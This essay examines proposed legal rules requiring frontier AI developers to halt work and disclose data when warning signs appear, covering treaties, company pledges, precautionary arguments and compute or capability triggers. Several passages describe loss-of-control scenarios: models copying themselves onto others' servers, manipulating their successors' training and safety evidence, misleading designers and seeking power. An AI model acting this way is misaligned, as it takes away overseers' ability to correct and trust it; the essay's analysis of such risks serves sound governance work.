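# Legal Triggers for Mandatory Halting and Data Disclosure by AI Developers

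## What a halt-and-disclose rule is, and which ones exist

A halt-and-disclose rule legally requires an AI developer to stop specified work and give specified data to an oversight body once a defined warning sign appears. The oversight body is a national or international authority that can order, confirm or lift the halt. Proposals for such rules usually cover frontier developers, which are companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and any state projects, that train AI models near the limit of current capability. As of early December 2026, no international agreement in force obliges any of them to halt. The closest equivalents are a European-led treaty that still lacks most of the ratifications it needs, company promises made at a 2024 summit in Seoul, and appeals by political leaders and scientists around the United Nations.

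Proposals differ a good deal in their wording, so it helps to start from a clause invented for the purpose:

> If a frontier developer finds, or is told by the oversight body, that one of its models has acted against its operators' intentions and that the operators could not promptly stop it, the developer shall stop all training and use of that model within 24 hours. Within 72 hours, it shall give the oversight body the model's activity logs, its safety test results and a written account of the event. The halt ends when the oversight body confirms that the developer has found and corrected the cause, or after 90 days unless the body renews it.

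The term "frontier developer" determines whom the clause binds, so it needs its own definition. Lawmakers have often used training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that go into training a model, because an authority can detect and count computing hardware. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025), a review of proposed treaties, lists thresholds from 10²¹ FLOP in one draft to 10²⁶ FLOP, the level above which a 2023 US executive order required developers to report to the government. The highest threshold is a hundred thousand times the lowest, and the lowest would cover many firms that are nowhere near the frontier.

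In this example, the trigger, the fact that makes the duty apply, is an incident. It could also be a test result or a measured speed of research. Somebody also has to determine that the trigger has been met. The phrase "or the oversight body notifies it" lets the oversight body act on its own finding, though it may know little beyond what the developer has told it. Without that phrase, the developer would decide whether the halt begins, even though it has the most to lose from one.

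The clause requires the developer to stop work on only one model. The developer could keep training that model's successor, and a lawyer might argue that a slightly altered copy is a different model. The duty to hand over data is also narrow, since it covers logs, test results and an account of the event but not, say, the model itself. Both deadlines run from the finding, not the event, so a slow internal investigation postpones them. The halt can end in two ways. Under the second, work resumes if the oversight body does nothing for 90 days, a default that determines who bears the risk of delay. Drafters who fear the danger more than the lost time would instead keep the halt in place until someone lifts it.

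### Training, deployment and loss of control

To train a model, a developer passes vast amounts of text and other data through a neural network while a program adjusts the network's internal numbers (its weights) to improve its predictions. This usually takes thousands of specialised chips running for weeks or months. Further rounds of training reward the behaviour the developer wants. The trained model is stored as a very large file. To deploy it, the developer loads that file onto servers and lets people or other programs use the model.

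Deployment often begins well before customers get a model, because developers use new models for their own code and experiments. A clause that stopped only public release would still allow this internal use. That gap may matter because a model used heavily inside an AI company could have the opportunity to manipulate the training of its successors and the evidence people use to judge their safety, according to the *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the safety policy of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models.

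Loss of control means that an AI system acts against its operators' intentions and they cannot promptly correct or stop it. A chatbot that invents a court case acts against its operators' intentions, but this is not loss of control because they can correct it or switch it off. Operators may be unable to stop a model that has copied itself onto someone else's servers. Scholefield and colleagues, citing the 2025 *International AI Safety Report*, write that the capabilities experts associate with loss of control include scheming, self-replication, offensive hacking and skill at AI development. Experts disagree about how likely or how near such scenarios are, which is one reason drafters argue over triggers.

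### How a treaty reaches a company

The invented clause could sit in four kinds of document, and its force would differ in each.

A treaty binds states, not companies, so each state that joins must have or pass a law that binds the companies under its jurisdiction. This can fail at several steps. A government first signs the treaty, which signals an intention, and then ratifies it, which is its consent to be bound. The treaty enters into force only when enough governments have ratified it, and the national law then has to exist and work. Companies in countries that do not join have no obligation to follow the treaty's rules.

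A statute binds companies directly, but only those within one legislature's authority. A licence condition goes further in that the regulator can stop the work by suspending the permit a developer needs to train or release a model, and the developer then has to make the case for starting again. A voluntary pledge is a company's own promise, so if the invented clause appeared only in a pledge, the developer could delete it the week before it would have applied.

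The Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence shows how the treaty route works in practice. The Council of Europe (2024), a human rights organisation of 46 states separate from the European Union, drew it up to keep AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Each party must adopt or maintain "appropriate legislative, administrative or other measures" to carry it out. For private companies, each party must declare whether it will apply the convention's own principles and obligations or take "other appropriate measures" with the same aim. The declarations in the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* already differ. Norway will apply the principles and obligations to private actors, the EU will do so through its existing AI Act, and Ukraine has chosen other measures, which it does not specify.

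### What the Council of Europe convention requires

Article 16(4) of the convention requires each party to "assess the need for a moratorium or ban" on certain uses of AI where it considers those uses incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. This falls short of a duty to halt. The obligation is on the state, which decides for itself whether a use is incompatible and may conclude from its assessment that nothing needs to stop. The article also covers only uses of AI systems, so a training run as such falls outside it.

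The exclusions in Article 3 widen the gap. The convention does not cover national defence, and no party has to apply it to activities that protect its national security interests. It also excludes research and development on systems not yet available for use, which covers most of what a frontier developer does before release, unless testing is done in a way that could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A lawyer could argue that this exception covers a test in which AI agents break out and attack a real organisation, though the drafters were probably not thinking of that case.

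The convention is a little stronger on disclosure. Article 14 requires parties to ensure that developers or users document systems that could significantly affect human rights, and that authorised bodies receive the information. Article 25 requires parties to exchange relevant information, including on risks that have arisen in research and in the private sector. Neither article sets a deadline, and Article 14 exists mainly so that people harmed by a system can contest what it did.

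The convention does not bind anyone yet. According to the Council of Europe, it needs five ratifications, including at least three from Council member states, and enters into force on the first day of the month after three more months have passed. On 23 October 2026, the Dutch Treaty Database listed 21 signatories, including the United States, the United Kingdom and Japan but not China. Only the EU, which is not a Council member state, had ratified it. Even if all the remaining ratifications had arrived the next day, the convention could not have entered into force before 1 February 2027.

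### What became of the Seoul promise

Companies have come closest to the invented clause in the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which the British and South Korean governments announced on 21 May 2024 at a summit in Seoul. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) lists the 16 original signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI, Zhipu.ai from China and G42 from the United Arab Emirates. They promised, "in the extreme", "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep its risks below certain thresholds.

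That sentence has a trigger and a halt, and it covers development as well as release. According to the law firm Freshfields, each company was to publish its own safety framework with the thresholds at which it would deem a risk intolerable. The weakness of this arrangement is that the company writes the trigger and also decides whether its model has met it. Sloan (2024) noted in *Tech companies have agreed to an AI 'kill switch'* that the agreement had no legal weight and defined no specific thresholds. However, 27 nations agreed at the same summit to develop shared risk thresholds, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*.

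Anthropic made a similar commitment before Seoul, in its first safety policy, from September 2023. The policy's system of safety levels "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety work fell behind, in the wording quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote the policy and dropped that commitment. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports one executive's explanation that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

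In the current version, in effect since 8 July 2026, Anthropic argues at more length that if one developer pauses while others press on with weak protections, the least careful developers set the pace and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research. The company now commits to delay in two situations. In the first, it has, or is about to have, a "highly capable" model (roughly, one that can automate AI research or dramatically speed it up) and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. In the second, it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, and its own precautions fall short of theirs. Neither commitment covers a close race in which at least one rival is careless, the situation that most worries many advocates of a halt. Anthropic says only that it would "strongly consider pausing"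 in that case.

The argument has some force, because a halt by one of several companies might well do little for safety. That supports a binding rule as much as it supports dropping a voluntary one. But the Seoul sentence contains no exception for what competitors do, and a promise to stop seems to mean little if it depends on them.

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic announced a six-week delay to strengthen its safeguards, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the delay could run longer if the company was not satisfied with its progress by January, according to CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026). News reports disagree about what was delayed. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, describes a pause on release, while ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over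 safety concerns* (2026) reports a delay to training. Under a statute, that difference would determine whether the company had complied. Here Anthropic had kept the freedom to decide, and it chose the trigger, scope and length itself. It also urged the US government to adopt training pauses, and Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the risk of losing control depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required)" to hold a model back.

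Newer pledges have focused on gathering and sharing information. *Finland's AI Safety Push* (Teige, 2026) reports that governments, researchers and large AI companies promised in Paris on 9 November 2026 to test the most powerful models for dangerous capabilities and to share warnings about serious incidents.

### Calls for binding limits at the United Nations

In September 2025, during the UN General Assembly, a group of scientists, former politicians and Nobel laureates launched the Global Call for AI Red Lines, which urges governments to reach an international agreement with "robust enforcement mechanisms" by the end of 2026. More than 300 prominent figures have signed, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic's chief information security officer, Jason Clinton. The red lines are prohibitions that hold "under any circumstances", such as a ban on giving AI systems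 the authority to launch nuclear weapons. They are standing limits that would apply from the first day of an agreement, whereas the invented clause is a conditional halt that requires nothing of a developer until its trigger is met. The campaign endorses no particular line and leaves the definitions to scientists and diplomats. Governments have not reached an agreement, and the deadline is less than four weeks away.

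A year later the appeal came from governments. The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), published on 21 September with Norway's prime minister as co-initiator, carried the names of 22 leaders, including two from Finland, one from each of 19 other countries and one from the European Commission. They want companies to accept mandatory testing before deployment and independent evaluation, and governments to share reports of serious incidents. They also ask UN members to "explore creating" an institution that could set standards, enable verification and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed". The text therefore contains a trigger, but it would lead only to a meeting. Neither the United States nor China, where most frontier developers are based, was on the list at publication.

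Aguirre (2026), in *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*, reports that President Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI that same week, while UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for the "responsible pacing" of AI. Aguirre heads the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that campaigns against the race to build superintelligence. He welcomed the leaders' calls but thought them too weak. He asked every country to require licences both before development and before release, and to halt work on the most dangerous capabilities, above all AI that improves itself.

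Political attention to AI has grown. In 2026, 135 leaders raised concerns about AI during the General Assembly's high-level week, up from three in 2017, according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026). At the Bridgetown summit in Barbados on 23 November, Guterres asked member states to develop a multilateral framework for AI risks within a year and set up independent oversight, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). He leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to press member states to act on these requests.

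## The precautionary argument for halting before harm is proved

No AI system has yet caused a catastrophe like those described in the appeals at the United Nations. A government that wants to make halts compulsory therefore has to explain why a warning sign is enough reason to stop lawful and profitable work. The usual explanation is the precautionary principle, the idea that a serious enough threat justifies protective action before anyone has proved that the harm will occur. The principle developed in environmental law, where critics have long argued that it is either trivial or incoherent, and most of that dispute also applies to AI.

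### What the legal texts require

The most quoted version of the precautionary principle is Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992). Under it, a government facing threats of "serious or irreversible damage" may not cite "lack of full scientific certainty" as a reason to postpone "cost-effective measures" against environmental degradation. Principle 15 does not specify how strong the evidence of a threat must be or which measure the government should take.

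A stronger version came out of a meeting of 32 scientists, lawyers, activists and others, convened by the Science and Environmental Health Network (SEHN) at Wingspread, a conference centre in Wisconsin. Their statement, printed in SEHN's announcement *Wingspread Conference on the Precautionary Principle* (1998), does not require the threat to be serious or irreversible, or the measures to be cost-effective. It also places the burden of proof on "the proponent of an activity, rather than the public". Under the Rio wording, a regulator could justify halting an AI training run on incomplete evidence, whereas under the Wingspread wording the developer would have to show that the run was safe.

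Neither text is a treaty, but customary international law, the rules that states follow because they accept them as binding, does oblige each state to prevent significant environmental harm to others. In a July 2025 advisory opinion on climate change, the International Court of Justice traced this duty back to a 1941 arbitration over fumes that drifted from a Canadian smelter into the United States. The arbitrators required "clear and convincing evidence" of injury, whereas the court holds that the duty applies before any harm has occurred, as long as there is a risk of significant harm. A state must take more care as the possible harm becomes more probable or more severe, and it has not met its obligation if it disregards "plausible indications of potential risks".

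The court treats precaution as part of this duty, and a month later the Institute of International Law (2025), an association of legal scholars, did the same for environmental harm in places outside any state's jurisdiction. But the precautionary principle is distinct from the duty of prevention. A state owes the duty to other states and breaks international law by neglecting it. The principle concerns how much a government needs to know before it acts, whether the people at risk live abroad or at home.

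The International Law Commission's *2001 Draft Articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities*, written by a UN body of legal experts, come closest to a halt-and-disclose rule in this area. The articles cover a low probability of disastrous harm as well as a high probability of significant harm. A state with reasonable grounds to fear harm from an activity in another country can ask for the risk assessment and, if the answer is unsatisfactory, for consultations. During the consultations, the other state must, if asked, suspend the activity "for a reasonable period" where appropriate. Both states must exchange information relevant to prevention, but the state where the activity takes place may withhold industrial secrets and data vital to its national security.

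The articles are only a draft, and they apply only to harm that an activity causes through its "physical consequences". A model that helped someone release a pathogen might qualify, but a model that emptied foreign bank accounts probably would not. The court's opinion is about the environment. A government could argue that it owes its neighbours the same care over AI, but that would extend existing law.

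### The argument and its premises

The precautionary case for a halt rests on four premises:

1. Advanced AI could cause harm that nobody can undo.
2. Science cannot say at what point that harm becomes likely.
3. By the time anyone has proof, it may be too late to act.
4. A halt is reversible, and its cost is bearable.

If all four hold, the law should require a halt when a credible warning sign appears, without waiting for proof.

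The evidence that the harm could be irreversible is mostly expert opinion. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) argue in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, that humanity would probably survive AI-driven economic upheaval, wars and new biological weapons. They doubt that it would survive AI systems that could permanently disempower it. They cite a 2023 survey in which 38% of respondents at top AI conferences put the chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, at 10% or more, assuming AI comes to outperform people at every task. Most respondents therefore gave a lower figure, and there are no past cases to check the answers against. But the precautionary argument requires only that the harm *could* be irreversible, and denying that would take a good deal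 of confidence.

The second premise is probably the best supported. According to Scher and colleagues, the field has no reliable way to predict when AI systems will develop dangerous capabilities. But if the danger is that unpredictable, it might arrive without any of the agreed warning signs, and a conditional halt would not be triggered. For the rule to work, some observable sign must usually precede a catastrophe, even though nobody can prove that one is coming.

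Past regulation gives some reason to worry about waiting for proof. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* notes that by the time scientists had established the link between asbestos and lung disease, it was often too late to prevent severe damage. In its commentary on the duty of prevention, the International Law Commission prefers prevention because compensation often cannot restore what was lost. With AI there may be even less time. In his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) worries that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of misaligned AI agents could take over the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. On that timeline, a regulator that needed a year to prove the danger would act too late.

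The last premise is the weakest because it depends heavily on how long the halt lasts. A developer can save a half-trained model and resume later, so a 90-day halt like the one in the invented clause mainly means lost money and time. Scher and colleagues have in mind a halt that could last decades. They concede that it would mean forgoing beneficial AI, burdening industry and financial markets, giving up the American lead, risking leaks of sensitive information and opening some paths to authoritarian abuse.

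The benefits lost during a halt are also not always recoverable. Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases in the next 5 to 10 years. If he is right, stopping all progress for even one year could lead to a great many deaths. Scher and colleagues would keep existing models in use and exempt specialised systems such as self-driving cars. That would reduce the loss, but some cures may need better general models than today's.

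### Why not wait and pause later?

Scher and colleagues argue that a government willing to accept these costs would find a pause much harder to enforce if it waited until the danger was closer. Until someone has trained a dangerous model, governments only need to control training. Afterwards they also need to control the use of that model, which takes more intrusive inspection. Meanwhile, AI chips spread to more places, and states may build secret facilities.

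Better algorithms add to the difficulty. By the estimate Scher and colleagues use, the computation needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. The smallest cluster of chips that inspectors have to watch shrinks at the same rate, so it is 81 times smaller after four years. Eventually ordinary consumer computers would be enough to reach that capability. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the neural network design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed about sevenfold on its own.

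Amodei, by contrast, thinks a pause in 2023, when campaigners first called for one, would have made little sense because researchers could not have done much with the time. That year's models could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree, so studying their alignment was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks today's models are worth studying, and that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. He wants to gain that time by slowing progress rather than halting it.

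These positions are compatible. Amodei asks when extra time would teach researchers the most, while Scher and colleagues ask how long a pause stays enforceable. Anyone who accepts both would want to pause after models became worth studying but before AI could do much of the work of improving AI, since faster progress in algorithms could make up for limits on hardware. By Amodei's account, that window is already closing. He writes that AI has advanced drastically faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because of its growing ability to build the next generation of AI. A trigger that requires much clearer evidence may take effect only after a halt has become harder to enforce.

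### Does precaution forbid every option?

The best-known objection comes from the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, whose *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003) calls the strong version of the principle "literally paralyzing". Every option, including doing nothing, creates some risk, so a rule against creating risks forbids all of them. For AI, continuing development risks a loss of control, while halting it risks leaving disease untreated and giving a less careful rival the lead.

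Sunstein thinks people overlook this because they attend to only some of the risks. They feel losses more than forgone gains, and they fear the dangers that come easily to mind. A news story about AI agents breaking into a company is easy to remember, but nobody can name the patients a delayed drug would have saved. Sunstein accepts spending money to guard against a small chance of disaster, but he objects to a principle that seems to settle the matter without a comparison of the risks on each side.

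The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, drawing on the economist Alan Randall, replies that Sunstein attacks a version of the precautionary principle that few people hold. Most versions apply only to severe dangers, and the harms of acting and not acting are rarely equal. In *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, the philosopher Daniel Steel argues that a minimum threshold of evidence is not enough, because the precaution may itself carry a risk that passes the threshold. He adds a consistency requirement, that the version of the principle used to justify a precaution must not also recommend against it, and an efficiency requirement, that cheaper precautions are preferable among those that pass the consistency test.

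Steel's test applies to rules such as "if there is credible evidence that an activity could cause an irreversible catastrophe, stop it". A 90-day halt on one model passes, since it is hard to see how the halt itself could cause such a catastrophe. A long halt in one country might not pass if a careless rival continues elsewhere. If closer monitoring would reduce the danger as much as a halt, monitoring is the more efficient choice.

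The philosopher Stephen Gardiner took a different route in 2006 by restricting the principle to cases that suit maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Maximin is too timid for general use. It would have a person turn down a large gain in most circumstances to avoid a slightly worse result in others. Gardiner therefore applies it only where four conditions hold, in the encyclopedia's wording of them:

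- Nobody can know the likelihoods of the outcomes, or knowledge of them is extremely insecure.
- The people deciding care relatively little about gains beyond the minimum that the cautious option guarantees.
- The other options have unacceptable outcomes.
- The outcomes are realistic.

An AI halt arguably meets the conditions about likelihoods and unacceptable outcomes, and the survey answers suggest that the threat is realistic enough to consider. The condition about gains is the obstacle, because someone waiting for a cure cares a great deal about what AI might add, and a halt that rivals ignore guarantees no minimum. Gardiner's version therefore suits a worldwide, verified halt much better than a national one.

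Steel objects that Gardiner's conditions make the decision so easy that most other rules would give the same answer, and *There is no core to precaution* (2009) argues that Gardiner's principle does not capture people's intuitions even in the central environmental cases. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) instead defends precaution on the ground that it can be reasonable to give bad outcomes extra weight even when their probabilities are known. This approach has the advantage of working with numbers, which seem necessary to answer Sunstein's objection.

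### A worked example of false alarms

Suppose that 1% of new frontier models are dangerous, and that a test catches 90% of the dangerous models and wrongly flags 5% of the safe ones. These figures are illustrative, and nobody has measured them for real models. Out of 2,000 models, 20 are dangerous, and the test flags 18 of them. It also flags 99 of the 1,980 safe models. Only 18 of the 117 flagged models, or about 15%, are dangerous. Most halts would be false alarms, even though the test is fairly accurate, because safe models far outnumber dangerous ones.

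That may still be acceptable. Suppose a halt costs $100 billion, a dangerous model would cause a loss of $10 trillion, and the halt has a 50% chance of averting that loss. If *p* is the probability that the model is dangerous, halting pays when

*p* × 50% × $10 trillion > $100 billion

or when *p* is above 2%. A flagged model, at 15%, is well over the line. Halting it averts an average loss of about $770 billion, which leaves a saving of about $670 billion after the cost of the halt. A model that passes the test has about a 0.1% chance of being dangerous, so halting it would waste money. So would halting every model without a test, since the average chance is only 1%.

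At the 2% threshold, a regulator would accept 49 false alarms for each dangerous model it halted. Scientists normally take more care to avoid false positives than false negatives, but the encyclopedia describes a common view that regulators should do the opposite, because wrongly believing a product is safe can be disastrous.

The result depends heavily on the share of models that are dangerous. If it is 0.1% instead of 1%, the same test flags 18 dangerous models and 999 safe ones out of 20,000. A flagged model then has a 1.8% chance of being dangerous, which is just below the threshold at which halting is worth the cost. Nobody knows which share is closer to the truth, and the size of the loss is just as uncertain. With a loss of $100 trillion, the threshold falls to 0.2%, and if extinction counts as an unlimited loss, any suspicion would justify a halt. Sunstein's problem then applies again,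 because any remote chance that the halt itself leads to extinction would count just as heavily.

A short halt may be worth more than this calculation suggests if researchers use it to learn something. A second test, equally accurate and fully independent, would raise the 15% to about 77% if it also flagged the model and lower it to about 2% if it did not. Randall argues more generally that the more evidence a precaution is likely to produce, the less evidence a government should need before taking it. But two tests of the same model are rarely independent, because a harmless quirk that sets off one may well set off the other.

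### What changes if rivals carry on

So far the halt has had an even chance of averting the loss. That is optimistic if other developers are about to build the same thing. Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause might buy around six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up, and that a pact between the United States and China without global enforcement would probably last a couple of years before another developer did. With the other figures unchanged, the case for a halt weakens as its chance of success falls:

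| Chance that the halt averts the loss | Halting pays if the chance of danger is above | Halt a flagged model (15%)? |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2% | Yes |
| 20% | 5% | Yes |
| 10% | 10% | Yes |
| 5% | 20% | No |
| 1% | 100% | No |

Halting a flagged model is no longer worthwhile once the halt's chance of success falls below about 6.5%. Competition can also raise the cost. If the halted developer permanently loses customers and the cost reaches $300 billion, a halt with a 10% chance of success is worthwhile only if the chance of danger exceeds 30%. If the halt lets a less careful developer take the lead, it might even make a catastrophe more likely, in which case no test result would justify the halt.

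The objection that rivals will carry on is weaker when the danger comes from the flagged model itself. If that model might escape its operators' control, halting it prevents the escape whatever rivals do. But if the danger comes from a capability that several developers are about to reach, one developer's halt mostly changes who reaches it first. The objection is therefore much stronger against a national halt to a whole line of research than against a halt to one misbehaving model.

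### Who has to prove what

The burden of proof determines who must supply the evidence for such estimates and who loses if it is missing. Sachs (2011), in *Rescuing the Strong Precautionary Principle from Its Critics*, defends placing this burden on firms, partly because doing so makes clear that they must research the risks of their activities. If regulators have to prove harm instead, a firm has a reason not to look for it.

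AI scientists made a similar demand in the *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), from the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). They want developers to show that their systems will not cross certain red lines, for example through rigorous tests, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs. Critics of the strong principle reply that nobody can prove the absence of all harm. The encyclopedia treats this as a misunderstanding, since the developer would have to show safety only to an agreed standard. That standard matters a great deal, because one that no developer could meet would amount to a ban.

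Opponents and proponents of an activity can also share the burden of proof. Under one proposal the encyclopedia describes, opponents would have to offer some evidence of serious or irreversible harm, and proponents would have to supply information about the activity to get approval. A halt-and-disclose rule divides the burden over time. The developer may work without proving anything until someone establishes that a warning sign has appeared, and then has to show that it has found and corrected the cause. In the invented clause, the burden returns to the oversight body after 90 days, because work resumes unless the body acts.

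### A risk limit borrowed from nuclear power

The standard of proof could be numerical. Under the Conditional AI Safety Treaty, a 2024 proposal, developers could continue building more general AI if they showed a regulator that the risk of losing control was below, for example, 0.002% (1 in 50,000) a year, a limit taken from nuclear reactors. Scher and colleagues also appeal to nuclear safety, noting that governments require strict safeguards against nuclear accidents that are far less likely and far less deadly than the AI accidents they fear. If the 10% chance of extinction that they attribute to many experts were spread over ten years, the risk would be about 1% a year, or 500 times the proposed limit.

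Nobody can currently measure the yearly risk that an AI system will escape control. Nuclear engineers break an accident into steps, such as a pump failing and then its backup failing, estimate how often each step occurs and combine the results. There is no comparable list of steps for an AI system escaping control, or record of how often each one happens. Experience alone would not help either, because showing with 95% confidence that the risk is below 1 in 50,000 a year would take about 150,000 years of operation without a failure. A thousand models running at once would need 150 years, and developers often replace their models within months.

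Expert judgement is the obvious substitute. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) considers asking a council of experts to estimate the likelihood of catastrophe over, say, 25 years, and ending an agreement if keeping it no longer made a catastrophe substantially less likely. The paper expects disputes, because a government might give more weight to unemployment than to rogue AI, or might be more or less cautious than the council. *How to Navigate Uncertainty About AI Consciousness* (2026) finds a related problem in proposals to protect AI systems that might be sentient. A probability threshold gives little guidance if nobody can say confidently which side of it a system falls on. A limit on risk likewise cannot settle a disagreement between one expert who puts a model's risk at 1% a year and another who puts it at 0.001%.

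The 0.002% figure could still serve as a long-term goal, but it would make a poor trigger. Toxicologists face a similar lack of knowledge when they use animal experiments to set safe doses for people. They usually divide the dose that seems acceptable in animals by 100. An AI law could likewise base its trigger on something measurable, such as a model's score on a test of hacking ability, and set it well below the level that looks dangerous. The size of the margin would be a matter of judgement, but developers and regulators could at least check whether a model had reached the trigger.

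## Triggers based on computing power, capabilities and research speed

For laws that set their trigger well below the danger level, drafters have mostly considered measuring the computing power that goes into a model, the capabilities of the finished model and the speed at which AI is helping to build better AI. An authority can measure all three before anything goes wrong, but they differ in how closely they track the danger, how early they give warning and how easily a developer could hide or manipulate them.

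### Counting the computation in a training run

Training compute is the easiest to calculate. Engineers use a rule of thumb:

training compute (FLOP) ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the model's weights. Tokens are the words and fragments of words that make up the training text. For each token, the model needs about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, to make a prediction. Working out how to adjust the weights afterwards takes about four more. A model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens therefore needs

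6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

The developer has to choose both numbers before training starts, so it can report the total computing power before the model exists, which is earlier than any test of the finished model could give warning. Lying about the total by a large factor would also be hard, because a run of this size needs many chips, and inspectors who could count them would notice the discrepancy.

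A legal definition still has to specify which computation counts. Many models use only some of their parameters for each token, and the formula should include only those. The formula also covers only the main training run, but developers now add a lot of reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and a program rewards its successes. If the law didn't count reinforcement learning, developers could stay under the limit by shifting work to it from the main run.

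The larger problem with compute triggers is that a model's training compute is only loosely related to how dangerous it is. A small model trained to find security flaws may be more dangerous than a big one trained on weather data.

### Two-level thresholds in draft treaties

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) proposes two thresholds to deal with this uncertainty. States would ban all AI systems, civilian or military, above a "Moratorium Threshold" of 10²⁴ FLOP. Between a "Danger Threshold" of 10²¹ FLOP and the Moratorium Threshold, developers would have to show that they were following safeguards such as outside audits, information security and predictions of dangerous capabilities. States would also have to practise stopping a training run before, or immediately after, it crossed the upper threshold.

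The 2025 draft by Scher and colleagues has the same upper limit, prohibiting new training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Its lower limit is higher, with approval and monitoring required from 10²² FLOP. Either draft would prohibit training the 70-billion-parameter model, which is not unusual in scale. Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10²⁴. They deliberately chose a low limit because nobody knows what scale of training would produce a dangerous model, and they think setting the limit too high would be much worse than setting it too low.

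The wording of a compute cap can matter as much as the number. Miotti's treaty defines FLOP as 32-bit operations, but developers do much of their training with 16-bit or 8-bit numbers, which chips process faster, so the cap, read literally, would barely apply to them. The treaty also bans possession of systems above the cap, so governments would have to make companies delete existing models that exceed it. The 2025 draft would leave those models in use.

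Both caps are standing limits and would make poor triggers for a conditional halt, because every frontier developer would trigger the halt on the first day. If training compute has kept to its long-run trend, the largest runs are now around 10²⁷ FLOP, a thousand times the cap. A conditional halt would need a higher threshold, and there is little evidence for choosing any particular one. The lower thresholds are more useful. A developer that crossed 10²² FLOP could be required to register the run and submit the model for testing, and the results could then determine whether the developer had to stop.

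### How a fixed cap erodes

A cap also weakens as algorithms improve. At the threefold yearly gain in efficiency that Scher and colleagues assume, a developer could soon build an equally capable model below the cap:

| Years from now | Compute needed to match the 70-billion-parameter model (FLOP) | Cap needed to stay as strict as 10²⁴ is today (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | 1.0 × 10²⁴ |
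| 1 | 2.1 × 10²⁴ | 3.3 × 10²³ |
| 2 | 7.0 × 10²³ | 1.1 × 10²³ |
| 3 | 2.3 × 10²³ | 3.7 × 10²² |
| 4 | 7.8 × 10²² | 1.2 × 10²² |

The model becomes legal to train after about 20 months, although it is just as capable as before. To prevent this, governments would have to cut the cap by two-thirds every year. The cap would then reach 10²² FLOP after a little over four years, which is the level at which the 2025 draft now starts to require approval.

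Miotti's treaty acknowledges this problem, describing both thresholds as "imperfect proxies" and requiring a conference at least once a year to review the upper one. Annual reviews might be frequent enough if progress were steady, but each reduction would cover more companies and universities, many of them doing harmless work, and their governments might resist. If the threshold stayed fixed, however, it would miss more dangerous work over time. Scher and colleagues would also restrict research into better algorithms, partly to keep thresholds useful for longer.

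### Red lines and early-warning thresholds

An authority could avoid the guesswork about compute by testing what a model can do. The usual starting point is a red line, a capability or action that no AI system should be allowed. The IDAIS scientists listed several in their 2024 statement on red lines. No system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help, carry out seriously damaging cyberattacks on its own, or substantially help people design weapons of mass destruction. A system also should not seek undue power or be able to consistently mislead its designers about whether it could cross the other lines.

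A red line is a poor trigger because it may be too late to halt a model that has crossed one. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) therefore adds early-warning thresholds, capability levels that indicate a model may be close to a red line or already over it. A model below these thresholds needs only limited testing, but once it exceeds them, the developer has to submit a safety case, a quantitative argument strong enough to convince the scientific community that the system's design is safe. States could require independent experts to approve the safety case "prior to further training or deployment".

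That last provision amounts to a conditional halt. A test result triggers the halt, and the developer may not continue until the experts approve its case. For a red line on cyberattacks, for example, the early-warning threshold might be the ability to break into a simulated company network with some human hints. A model at that threshold could not yet do the same unaided against a well-defended target.

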